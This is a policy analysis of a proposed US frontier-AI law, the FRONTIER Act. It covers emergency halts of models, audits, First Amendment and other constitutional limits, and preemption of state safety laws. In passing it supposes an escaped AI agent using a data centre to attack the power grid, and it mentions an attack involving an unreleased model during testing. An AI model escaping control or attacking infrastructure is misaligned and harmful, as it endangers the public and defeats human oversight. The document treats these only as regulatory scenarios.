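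The FRONTIER Act also assumes that a developer can shut its model down. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep that ability. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

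Lieu's bill would be a useful addition but a poor replacement. It covers only systems that a company offers to outsiders, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack, which happened less than two weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill, began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might well not have covered it. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, which is a long time if an agent is still running.

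### Copies and descendants

An order to halt a model under the FRONTIER Act automatically extends to modified versions of that model, such as fine-tuned or compressed ones. It also covers any model developed after the order and trained largely on the halted model's outputs or weights. Without this rule, a company could evade the order by distilling the halted model into a new one.

But the order doesn't automatically cover a model that the company distilled the week before. The Secretary could add that model by name if it counted as a frontier model. However, a distilled model may take too little computing to train to qualify as one, and then the Secretary probably couldn't halt it.

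The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows about the order and works with them on the halted activity. A cloud company that kept running the model for the developer would therefore risk violating it. The order probably wouldn't bind an unconnected start-up that had trained its own model on the halted model's answers, but the Secretary could issue a separate order if the start-up was a frontier developer.

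Models with published weights are the hardest to halt. An order can require the developer to take down its own copy and stop updating the model, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded. If 50,000 people had downloaded the weights and 99% of them deleted their copies, 500 people would still have the weights and could make more copies.

An order against an open-weight model has to come before the weights are published. A very large developer's IVO would probably know about its plans to publish, but the government might first learn of another developer's plans from the transparency report published with the weights. A short notice period before any frontier developer publishes weights would give the Secretary a chance to act.

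### The June order against Anthropic

The government has already halted a model without any of these procedures. The 12 June order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on export controls, laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the decision unprecedented and the abrupt start of a de facto licensing regime for frontier AI. He takes no position on whether the order was wise, since that depends on how serious the vulnerability was.

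Bullock objects to how the government acted, using powers designed for other purposes, on questionable legal grounds, and with "no due process for the affected company". Due process generally means that the government must tell people why it is acting against them and give them a fair chance to answer. The main export-control statute, passed in 2018, also exempts decisions made under it from the general law on court review of federal agencies.

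Under section 8, Anthropic would have received written reasons, access to the government's evidence and a description of what would end the order, but not necessarily a faster result. Its negotiations with the government took 18 days, while under section 8 a hearing decision could take 30 days from the application and a provisional order could last 45. Anthropic's quickest formal route would have been to apply for rescission, with an answer due in 14 days. Section 8 would therefore largely meet Bullock's objection, but a company in Anthropic's position would still be unlikely to reach a judge in time.

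### One route, on one ground

The Act would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block any action taken outside section 8 in whole or "substantial part" on that ground. Another law could authorise such an action only if that law expressly referred to section 8.

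This clause might not have prevented the June order. If the officials who objected to a narrow jailbreak never claimed that a catastrophe was imminent, they could have argued that the clause didn't apply, and Anthropic would have needed evidence that they had a different motive. Strangely, a company would then get reasons and a hearing when officials feared mass deaths, but perhaps neither when they feared a milder harm. Congress could extend the clause to any federal order that restricts a frontier model because of its dangerous abilities.

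The clause could also hinder the response to an emergency. Suppose FBI agents want to disconnect a data centre that an escaped AI agent is using to attack the power grid. They would be limiting a company's use of a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so on a literal reading they would first need an order from the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could issue one within minutes, but might be unreachable or disagree. An exception for urgent law enforcement and military action, lasting perhaps 48 hours, would remove the problem.

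### The Senate alternative

Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the Senate's September talks on letting the government block the release of unsafe models. Reuters reported that companies would be able to challenge a decision in federal court, and that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

This power could reach further than section 8 because a model can be unsafe without posing an imminent danger. The proposed duty of care might supply the missing standard by letting the government block a model if its developer had failed to take reasonable steps against catastrophe. But the reports describe a power over releases, and a power limited to releases wouldn't cover a model that a company used only internally.

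The law could let the government block a model first and leave the company to sue, in which case the company would bear the losses from any delay. Or it could require officials to persuade a judge first, which would leave the public exposed to the risk until the judge ruled. Reuters' account of companies challenging a decision suggests the first arrangement, which is also the basic structure of section 8, although the senators might have let companies reach a judge sooner.

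*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Nobody had published a text by mid-September, and by 29 September *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. In October, Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, released her own framework for catastrophic risks, Law360 reported.

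### Who should decide

The main argument for giving the decision to the Secretary of Commerce is speed. One official can act within hours, with help from CAISI's testers in the same department. Voters can also hold the president responsible for the result.

The Secretary serves at the president's pleasure and leads a department whose traditional job is to promote American business. The Under Secretary for AI Security wouldn't be much of a check, because the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and only has to consult them before acting. A Secretary could halt a critic's model just before an important launch, or extract a concession by threatening to. The bill requires final orders to be published but not provisional ones, and a private threat might leave no record.

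The risk that the Secretary fails to act is at least as great. Bullock notes that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Halting a leading model would immediately anger the developer's customers and investors, whereas the catastrophe might never happen. Under the bill, the Secretary doesn't have to answer an IVO's referral. Congress would receive a report every six months on the orders issued, but the report wouldn't have to list the referrals the Secretary rejected.

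A judge would be harder for the White House to pressure. Courts can also act quickly. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours and, if necessary, without hearing the other side. But few judges could assess a dispute about a model's abilities without expert help. Courts also act only when someone brings a case, so requiring a judge's approval would do more to prevent misuse of the power to halt a model than to prevent failure to use it.

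An independent commission could have both technical expertise and some independence from the president. Its members would serve fixed terms, as members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission do. But the commission would take years to set up, and its members may struggle to agree at short notice. It might also be less independent than its designers intended, because Supreme Court decisions since 2020 have narrowed Congress's power to protect the heads of agencies from dismissal.

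The best arrangement would probably let the Secretary halt a model immediately, with the order lapsing after 14 days unless a judge found good evidence for it. The Secretary could still act as quickly as under section 8, and the wait for a judge would fall from about six weeks to two.

To keep the Secretary from ignoring IVO referrals, Congress could require the Secretary to answer each one in writing within three days and send a copy to the congressional committees. If the Secretary declined to act, the IVO could ask the same judge for a temporary order. An IVO might sometimes be wrong, but the judge could reject a weak case. IVOs also depend on their clients for fees, so they are unlikely to take a client to court without a serious reason.

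## Constitutional limits on compelled audits

A developer that objected to the FRONTIER Act could ask a court to strike down parts of it. The developer's best argument would be against the public reports the Act requires, because courts have recently blocked several similar requirements. Arguments about private verifiers, government access to records, lost trade secrets and fines are weaker, and Congress could answer most of them with small changes to the bill. No court appears to have ruled on a law requiring AI safety audits, so it is uncertain how judges would apply older cases to the Act.

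### Private verifiers

Congress can't give a private group the power to regulate other people. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal agree with miners on working hours that would bind every other producer. The Court objected especially to companies regulating their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

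The Court took the same approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company estimates how much money the government's phone and internet subsidies will need each quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set a charge on phone companies. Six of the nine justices found this lawful because the FCC remains in control, even though its rules treat the estimates as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days. A private body may therefore do technical work and make recommendations if officials can overrule it, but the Court has not specified how closely officials must review that work.

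An IVO would probably pass this test because the Under Secretary approves its methods and can order another assessment, and because developers don't have to follow its recommendations.

The risk would grow if the Under Secretary made an IVO's recommendations binding by requiring every safety framework to include a promise to adopt them. A developer would then have to follow a private body's recommendations or risk a fine, even if no official had agreed with them. In 2024, a federal appeals court in New Orleans objected to a similar arrangement in horse racing, where a private authority could investigate and punish rule-breakers and a federal agency reviewed its decisions only afterwards. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2025 and told the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of *Consumers' Research*. The ruling is no longer precedent, but a developer could still make the same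 argument.

The promise would also depend on a broad reading of the Under Secretary's power to make rules. Bullock warned in the June draft that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read such powers broadly. He recommended putting a clear enforcement power in the statute.

Congress could solve both problems by letting only the Under Secretary order a correction. It should also require the Under Secretary to review each adverse report within, say, 30 days. The U.S. House text requires a review of developers' incident reports but not of the IVOs' assessments, so a developer could argue that nobody in government supervises the IVOs.

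It would be harder to defend letting an IVO ask a judge to halt a model when the Secretary ignores its warnings. A plaintiff in federal court ordinarily must have suffered an injury or be about to suffer one, and an IVO would have no such injury. Congress could instead give the right to sue to state attorneys general, who can at least point to the danger to their residents.

### What a company can be made to publish

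When the government makes a company publish something, it regulates the company's speech, so the First Amendment applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts use:

- *Strict scrutiny* is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
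- *Intermediate scrutiny* applies to commercial speech, which roughly means speech connected with a sale. The law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* standard is the easiest to meet. It allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

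The last standard comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that they might still owe court costs. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this standard to a California law that required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The notice was factual, but the Court considered abortion a controversial subject.

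Since then, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, has blocked several laws that required companies to discuss risks or disputed topics. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), the court objected that each company had to restate its practices "in language prescribed by the State". However, the court suggested that a state could make companies disclose their existing policies.

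In another 2024 case, the court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their products exposed children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the risk. The court applied the First Amendment even though state officials would have kept the resulting reports confidential. A confidential report to the Under Secretary might therefore be open to challenge too.

The closest precedent for safety frameworks is a climate disclosure case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. The Ninth Circuit ruled on two California laws in that case on 9 November 2026, at a preliminary stage. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court let the state require large companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court treated those figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate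 scrutiny. But it found that the state probably couldn't make companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. The risk reports required predictions about matters such as future lawsuits and legislation, and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

The vote was 2–1. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, Judge Bennett would have blocked the emissions figures as well, because he didn't think potential usefulness to investors was enough to make disclosures commercial speech. The full court or the Supreme Court could still take up the dispute.

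### xAI's challenge in California

The main ruling so far on an AI transparency law concerns AB 2013, which requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains personal information. The AI company xAI sued, and on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued.

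Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because people could use them to choose between AI models. xAI argued that California was trying to influence what its models say by exposing bias in their training data, but Bernal noted that the language xAI relied on came from a group that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the law itself. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his opinion at length.

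The ruling for California was cautious. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that Bernal seemed inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial but still applied intermediate scrutiny, because the Supreme Court has used the *Zauderer* standard only against misleading advertising. Bernal thought it too early to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary, and said xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

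xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supported California on the speech claim. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, it argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products. At the hearing on 18 November, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent rulings in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

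A win for California would help Congress less than it might seem, because a training-data summary describes what a company has already done, while much of a safety assessment is about what might happen.

### How the Act's reports would fare

The FRONTIER Act requires companies to publish both facts and opinions. The risk ratings in the table are predictions based mainly on Ninth Circuit decisions.

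| What the developer must publish | How a court might see it | Risk of losing in court |
|---|---|---|
| A model's release date, languages and intended use | Facts about a product | Low |
| A compliance audit | Mostly findings about whether the company kept its promises | Low to moderate |
| A safety framework | A description of the company's practices, including its judgments about risk | Moderate |
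| Results of its own risk assessments | Test scores mixed with forecasts | Moderate |
| Reasons for a material change to its framework | The company's own opinion | Moderate |
| The IVO's report and a summary of its findings | Another body's opinion of the company's safeguards | High |

A developer would compare its framework to California's climate-risk reports. At the January hearing in the Ninth Circuit challenge to those reports, one judge asked how a company could discuss scenarios, governance and risk management without making evaluative judgments, according to Mondaq's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*. A safety framework covers much the same topics. The developer could also cite decisions blocking cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods. Scientific disagreement about those risks made the warnings too controversial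 for the *Zauderer* standard, and experts disagree at least as much about catastrophic risk from AI.

The government would have good replies. California asked companies how climate change might hurt their business, whereas the Act requires them to disclose what their own products might do to other people, which customers have an obvious reason to know. The developer also chooses its own risk thresholds and describes them in its own words, so the framework requirement is less like the one in *X Corp.* This second reply would be weaker if the Under Secretary dictated the categories and vocabulary by regulation.

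The customer argument is weaker for models that a company uses only internally. Nobody is deciding whether to buy them, so a court might not treat a report on them as commercial speech.

Even under strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest. The parties would instead dispute whether the government could serve that interest without compelling the company to speak. In *Sanchez*, the court suggested that California could encourage voluntary reporting, produce its own estimates or regulate emissions directly. A developer could likewise point out that the Under Secretary already receives the IVO's full report and could publish it.

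Congress should adopt that suggestion. If the Under Secretary published a redacted version of each IVO report, the public would get the same information and the company wouldn't have to post an opinion it rejects. The bill would need to set a deadline, and should let the IVO publish the redacted version itself if the Under Secretary missed that deadline. Otherwise, an administration could protect a favoured company by not publishing its report.

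Congress could ask for facts wherever possible in the documents that developers still had to publish. A rule requiring a company to list its tests, their results and the person who approved the release would be easier to defend than one requiring it to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. A rule requiring companies to install a particular safeguard would raise few speech problems, because it would regulate what they do. The First Amendment may therefore be a bigger obstacle to a light law that relies on publicity than to a stricter one that sets safety requirements.

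Congress would also need evidence. In *Sanchez*, California said its emissions rules would prevent misleading environmental claims, but the court found too little in the record to support this. Hearings on what customers need to know about frontier models, and why voluntary reports don't include it, would give the government's lawyers evidence to cite.

### Inspections without a warrant

Los Angeles used to require hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could get up to six months in jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck the rule down because owners could not have a neutral person review the demand before they faced punishment for refusing. The government needs no such review in *closely regulated* industries, but the Court has recognised only four: liquor, firearms, mining and car dismantling. AI would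 probably not become a fifth soon, although its dangers might persuade a court.

The Fourth Amendment, which *Patel* applied, restrains the government, not private companies. But in a 1989 case about drug tests on railway workers, the Court held that private railways carrying out tests under federal rules could count as agents of the government. A developer could make the same argument about an auditor that the law requires it to admit. A developer that refused to hand over a record could face daily fines, and the bill gives it no way to get a ruling first.

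Federal officials can also ask for an IVO's unredacted files, but because of the apparent drafting mistake in the bill's list of penalties, a developer that refuses can't be fined. The Attorney General would have to ask a judge for an injunction. By accident, this gives the developer the review that *Patel* requires. If Congress corrected the mistake by adding a fine, it would also have to add a review to avoid a constitutional problem.

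A single clause could cover requests from both auditors and officials. A developer that objected to a request would have five days to take the dispute to a judge or a neutral hearing officer, who would rule within ten more days. Fines would not build up during that time, and the developer would have to preserve the requested records. This would also give auditors a faster way to settle disputes over access than an ordinary lawsuit.

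### Trade secrets

A company can permanently lose a trade secret if the government publishes it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay for disclosing them. Monsanto had given health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell pesticides. The law promised confidentiality in some circumstances for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, and breaking that promise could be a taking that required compensation. Monsanto had no takings claim for data it submitted after 1978, because it knew the new disclosure rules and chose to apply anyway.

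Congress should therefore state in advance what the government may disclose, and then keep to it. But advance notice may not be enough. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court said that selling an ordinary product is not a special government benefit, unlike permission to sell hazardous pesticides. A developer could argue that it has a right to sell AI models and shouldn't have to give up its trade secrets in return.

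The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids the constitutional question by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Sharing a trade secret confidentially with an auditor doesn't end its legal protection, though a leak might. The provision most open to challenge is the Under Secretary's power to decide that a redaction is too broad. The bill doesn't specify what happens after that decision or give the company time to go to court before publication. Delaying publication for 14 days after each decision would allow a judge to intervene while the information was still secret.

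In xAI's lawsuit, Bernal accepted that training data could in principle contain trade secrets but found the company's claims too general. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries under the same law without apparent difficulty. A developer challenging the Act would need to identify specific trade secrets that the redaction rules failed to protect.

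### Fines and juries

The Securities and Exchange Commission used to impose some fines through its own judges. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a hedge fund manager accused of securities fraud was entitled to a jury trial when the agency sought civil penalties. The Court reasoned that such a case closely resembled an ordinary fraud lawsuit.

It is less clear how far *Jarkesy* reaches beyond fraud, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't depend on the answer, because every fine requires a lawsuit in which the developer can ask for a jury. The Secretary's internal hearing on an emergency order also avoids the jury problem, because its purpose is to decide whether a model is dangerous, not to punish the company.

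Jury trials would slow enforcement, since a trial could take years. Congress could let the Under Secretary propose a fine that the company may either pay or contest in court. Most companies would probably pay small fines for late paperwork, and a company accused of something serious would keep its right to a jury.

### If a court strikes down part of the law

After *Sanchez*, a lower court must decide whether California's valid emissions rules can survive without the invalid ones. The state's law includes a *severability clause*, which directs courts to keep the rest of a law when they strike down one part. The July bill has no such clause. Adding one would have no downside, although courts usually try to keep the valid parts of a law even without one.

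The clause would need an exception for the provision that displaces state law. If a court struck down the IVOs' assessments because Congress had given IVOs too much power, but left that provision in place, the federal government would no longer require audits and states would be unable to. Without that provision, a state could require them itself, because the federal limit on private delegation doesn't apply to state legislatures. Congress could provide that states regain their power over any duty that a court removes from the federal law.

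## How far federal law should displace state law

Federal law can override state law on the same subject, which lawyers call *preemption*. Congress can set a *ceiling*, which stops states from demanding more than federal law does, or a *floor*, which lets them demand more but not less. The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets a ceiling on several safety duties that states can place on AI developers. Trahan's November revision would replace that ceiling with a floor.

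### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers.

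New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties are similar, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and large ones must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 follows the same general pattern and is the only one of the three to require independent audits, which begin in 2028.

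The June draft's rules for frontier models closely tracked all three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Unlike the California and New York laws, the July bill requires audits. It also sets a much lower revenue threshold for large developers, at $50 million over three years, but does not protect whistleblowers. Replacing the state laws with the federal one would strengthen some duties, though not until a year or more after enactment, and would prevent states from adding new ones.

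### What each proposal would displace

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | For how long | Federal duties in exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Most rules specific to AI | 10 years | None |
| June 2026 draft | Laws on the development of AI models | 3 years | Frameworks, incident reports and audits, also for 3 years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports, mostly about catastrophic risk | No end date | Similar duties, with no end date |
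| Senate talks, September 2026 | State AI laws, with no published details | Not reported | A duty of care, and a government power to block models |
| Reworked House bill, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Not reported | Wider incident reporting, and new duties on AI systems that help build their successors |

The moratorium would have displaced state laws without replacing them. ARI (2025) warned that both the House and Senate versions would curb requirements for frontier models, such as those in the RAISE Act, and many rules on other kinds of AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

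The White House still wants broad preemption. Its March framework, as described in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026), asked Congress to displace state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". It would spare rules on a state's own use of AI and general laws, including those that protect children. The framework opposed creating a federal body to write rules for AI broadly, so it offered much less in exchange for preemption than the House bills do.

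The administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that a December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado rewrote its act before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding can make a state back down. A federal statute that expressly preserved stricter state laws would make such threats less credible.

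The June draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* cites a document from Trahan's office that listed among these laws AB 2013, California's training-data law, and part of SB 942, on watermarking AI-generated content. The document described the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

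Hendrix notes that the draft preserved state authority over activities at or after a model's deployment. That limit would have been hard to apply, because a safety framework covers both training and release. California could have argued that the ban didn't cover its transparency reports, which are due when a company deploys a model.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act is narrower. It covers disclosures about a model's training only if they relate to catastrophic risk, so AB 2013 and the watermarking rules would probably survive.

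The Senate negotiators also planned to override state AI laws, Stan reported in September.

### What counts as a new obligation

Under Section 9, no state may "adopt or enforce" a requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in the listed subjects. The U.S. House text doesn't define "new", and courts could read the word in at least three ways.

| A state obligation is new if | What happens to SB 53 | What California could do next |
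|---|---|---|
| The state imposed it after Congress passed the Act | It survives | Enforce SB 53, but not add audits |
| The Act doesn't already impose it | The parts that match the Act survive | Copy federal duties into state law and enforce them |
| State law created it specially for AI developers | Its duties on transparency and incidents fall | Rely on general laws and on subjects outside section 9 |

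The sponsors evidently intend the widest of these bans. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But the summary isn't part of the law, and some judges would give it little weight. Courts also usually try to give every word some effect, and the sponsors' reading leaves "new" with almost none.

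States can't count on courts to presume that Congress meant to leave their health and safety laws in place. Courts have often presumed this, but in a 2016 case about Puerto Rico's debts, the Supreme Court declined to do so for a statute with an express preemption clause. It looked only at the clause's wording.

Illinois would have a difficult case even if "new" referred to the date of the state's law. If Congress passed the Act in 2027, the state would already have adopted its audit requirement, but developers would not yet have had to comply with it. California and New York could face the same dispute over regulations they issued later under their existing laws.

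The word "substantive" is unclear too. A rule requiring a developer to send New York a copy of its federal incident report might be only procedural. A higher fine for breaking an existing duty arguably creates no obligation. On that argument, a state whose duties on developers survived preemption could raise its maximum fine from $1 million to $10 million.

Congress could settle most of this by saying whether the clause covers laws adopted before the Act. If it wants to let states enforce duties identical to the federal ones, it could use the wording of the federal law on medical devices, which displaces state requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" its own. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that this wording does not displace state duties that match federal ones.

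### The edges of section 9

Section 9 defines a developer as almost anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size, excluding companies that only deploy one. The breadth of this definition matters less for transparency and auditing, because those parts of the clause concern catastrophic risk, which the Act defines in terms of frontier models.

The incident-reporting part has no such limit. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and its examples include any material failure of a safety mitigation. Read literally, section 9 would stop a state from requiring the maker of diagnostic software to report errors that had injured patients, although the state could require hospitals to make the same reports. The clause's heading refers to "frontier AI", which would help the state in court. Still, ARI has good reason to warn that the drafting could reach laws protecting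 patients and consumers. Congress could avoid the problem by limiting the clause to critical safety incidents at frontier developers.

The clause also blocks state duties where the Act imposes none. Under the Act, a frontier developer with almost no revenue, as SSI may be, does not have to publish a framework or have an auditor. Section 9 would stop California from requiring either. The better rule would displace a state duty only if the Act imposes a corresponding duty on the same developer.

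In other respects the clause leaves states a surprising amount of power. Laws that require every model to have a filter against questions about biological weapons, or that make developers pay for any catastrophe their models cause, are not about disclosure, auditing or incident reports. So California could perhaps order a company to install a filter, but not to publish the filter's test results. Section 9 might not even stop a state from ordering a halt, because section 8's limits on who may halt a model apply only to federal officials.

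A developer could still argue that such a law obstructed the federal scheme. In a 2000 case about airbags, the Supreme Court held that courts can set aside a conflicting state rule even if the federal law's express preemption clause doesn't cover it. A state order to halt a model that the Commerce Secretary had just decided to leave running would be an obvious target for this argument.

Section 9 would probably block the public safety plans and incident reports in Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, but leave other parts of the bill intact. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would also require a child protection plan for some chatbots, and that duty would survive under an exception for laws protecting minors. The right for whistleblowers to sue would probably survive too, because section 9 covers disclosures by a developer, not by its employees. Utah could therefore protect an engineer who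 reported a stolen model, even though it couldn't require the company to report the theft.

### A gap between state and federal duties

Section 9 has no start date, so by default it would take effect when the president signs the bill, but most of the developers' federal duties would begin later. The calendar below assumes that the president signs the July text on 1 July 2027, that the sponsors' reading of "new" is correct, and that the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO exactly a year after enactment.

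| Date | State law | Federal law |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | California and New York require frameworks and incident reports | No duties yet |
| 1 July 2027 | States can no longer enforce these duties | Transparency reports on new models begin |
| 28 December 2027 | No change | The Under Secretary's main regulations and the incident-reporting system are due |
| Start of 2028 | Illinois's audit requirement would have begun | No audit duty yet |
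| 1 July 2028 | No change | Large developers must publish a framework, register and hire a compliance auditor; the first IVO gets its licence |
| 1 July 2029 | No change | Very large developers must have hired an IVO |
| 1 January 2030 | No change | The first adequacy reports are due |

For the first 180 days, a developer might not have to tell any regulator about a stolen model. Suppose a company discovers on 10 August 2027 that someone has copied its weights. New York's law would have required a report by 13 August and California's by 25 August. The federal bill would require the company to report through a system that the Under Secretary has until late December to create. If the theft put lives at imminent risk, the company would have to tell the police within 24 hours, since that duty doesn't depend on the new system. Otherwise it could wait until the system opens, and the bill doesn't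 clearly require it to report earlier incidents then.

The gap for frameworks would last a year. Companies would probably leave their current frameworks online, and a state could still use its general consumer protection law against a company that lied to customers. But no law written for frontier developers would require a company to follow its framework during that year.

During the two and a half years before the first federal adequacy reports, California and New York would be unable to create audit requirements of their own. Neither state requires audits now, so they would lose an opportunity rather than an existing check on developers. ARI similarly argues that preemption would be immediate, but the market for verifiers would take years to develop.

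### The case for one national rule

A developer usually releases the same model in every state, and state borders would not contain an engineered pathogen. Keith reports that even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Federal officials also have classified intelligence and CAISI's testers, which no state can match.

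Separate state audit systems would waste scarce expertise. If three states each required their own annual audit of eight developers, the same small group of specialists would have to do 24 audits a year. Some of that work would find new problems, but much of it would repeat the same interviews and record checks. Each state that received detailed reports of security failures would also give thieves another place to steal them from.

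There is also a democratic argument for federal rules. If California's rules determine how a company trains a model that it sells everywhere, California's legislators are in effect making policy for Texans, who can't vote them out, whereas voters in both states elect Congress.

Industry objects more broadly to the cost of differing state laws. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, said in June that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would put the country behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. At the December panel, Schruers gave the example of online safety laws, some of which require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. He thought conflicting rules would hurt small businesses most.

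Those are good reasons to prevent contradictory rules, but the frontier laws don't yet contradict one another. A company can meet the deadlines in both California and New York by reporting every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The laws' main duties also apply only to large companies, which can afford lawyers. The case for uniformity therefore rests mainly on future laws, since compliance could become a real burden if ten more states adopted different definitions and audit standards.

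CCIA estimates that displacing state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, including the 131 that CCIA counted as enacted in 2025, so it is of very little use for judging the value of displacing three laws on catastrophic risk.

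Preemption could also help the bill's sponsors win votes for an audit law, since companies that want a single rulebook have a reason to accept stronger federal duties in return. But it could lose votes too. The Washington Examiner reported that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter" in June.

If federal law permanently displaces state law in this area, Congress will have fewer tested ideas to copy when the federal rules need replacing. LawAI, the institute where Bullock works, found that the June draft's reporting duties resembled those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. For that draft, Congress could copy rules that states had already written and companies had begun to follow.

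### A federal floor

Trahan's revised bill would keep any state law that protected people more than the federal one. Developers would gain less from this than from a federal ceiling on state rules, because they would still have to follow the strictest state's law. Removing weaker state laws would barely help them. For example, a company that reports a theft to the federal government within 72 hours can meet California's 15-day deadline by sending the state the same report. States would keep nearly all their power, and the federal duties would still protect residents of states that did nothing.

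Deciding whether federal or state law protects people more can be difficult. A state might require audits twice a year but let any consultant carry them out, so its audits would be more frequent than the federal ones but probably worse. Another state might have weaker audit rules but strong protection for whistleblowers. Comparing whole laws would give an arbitrary answer, so the bill should compare one duty at a time. The federal audit rule could then replace the state's, while the state's whistleblower rule would remain.

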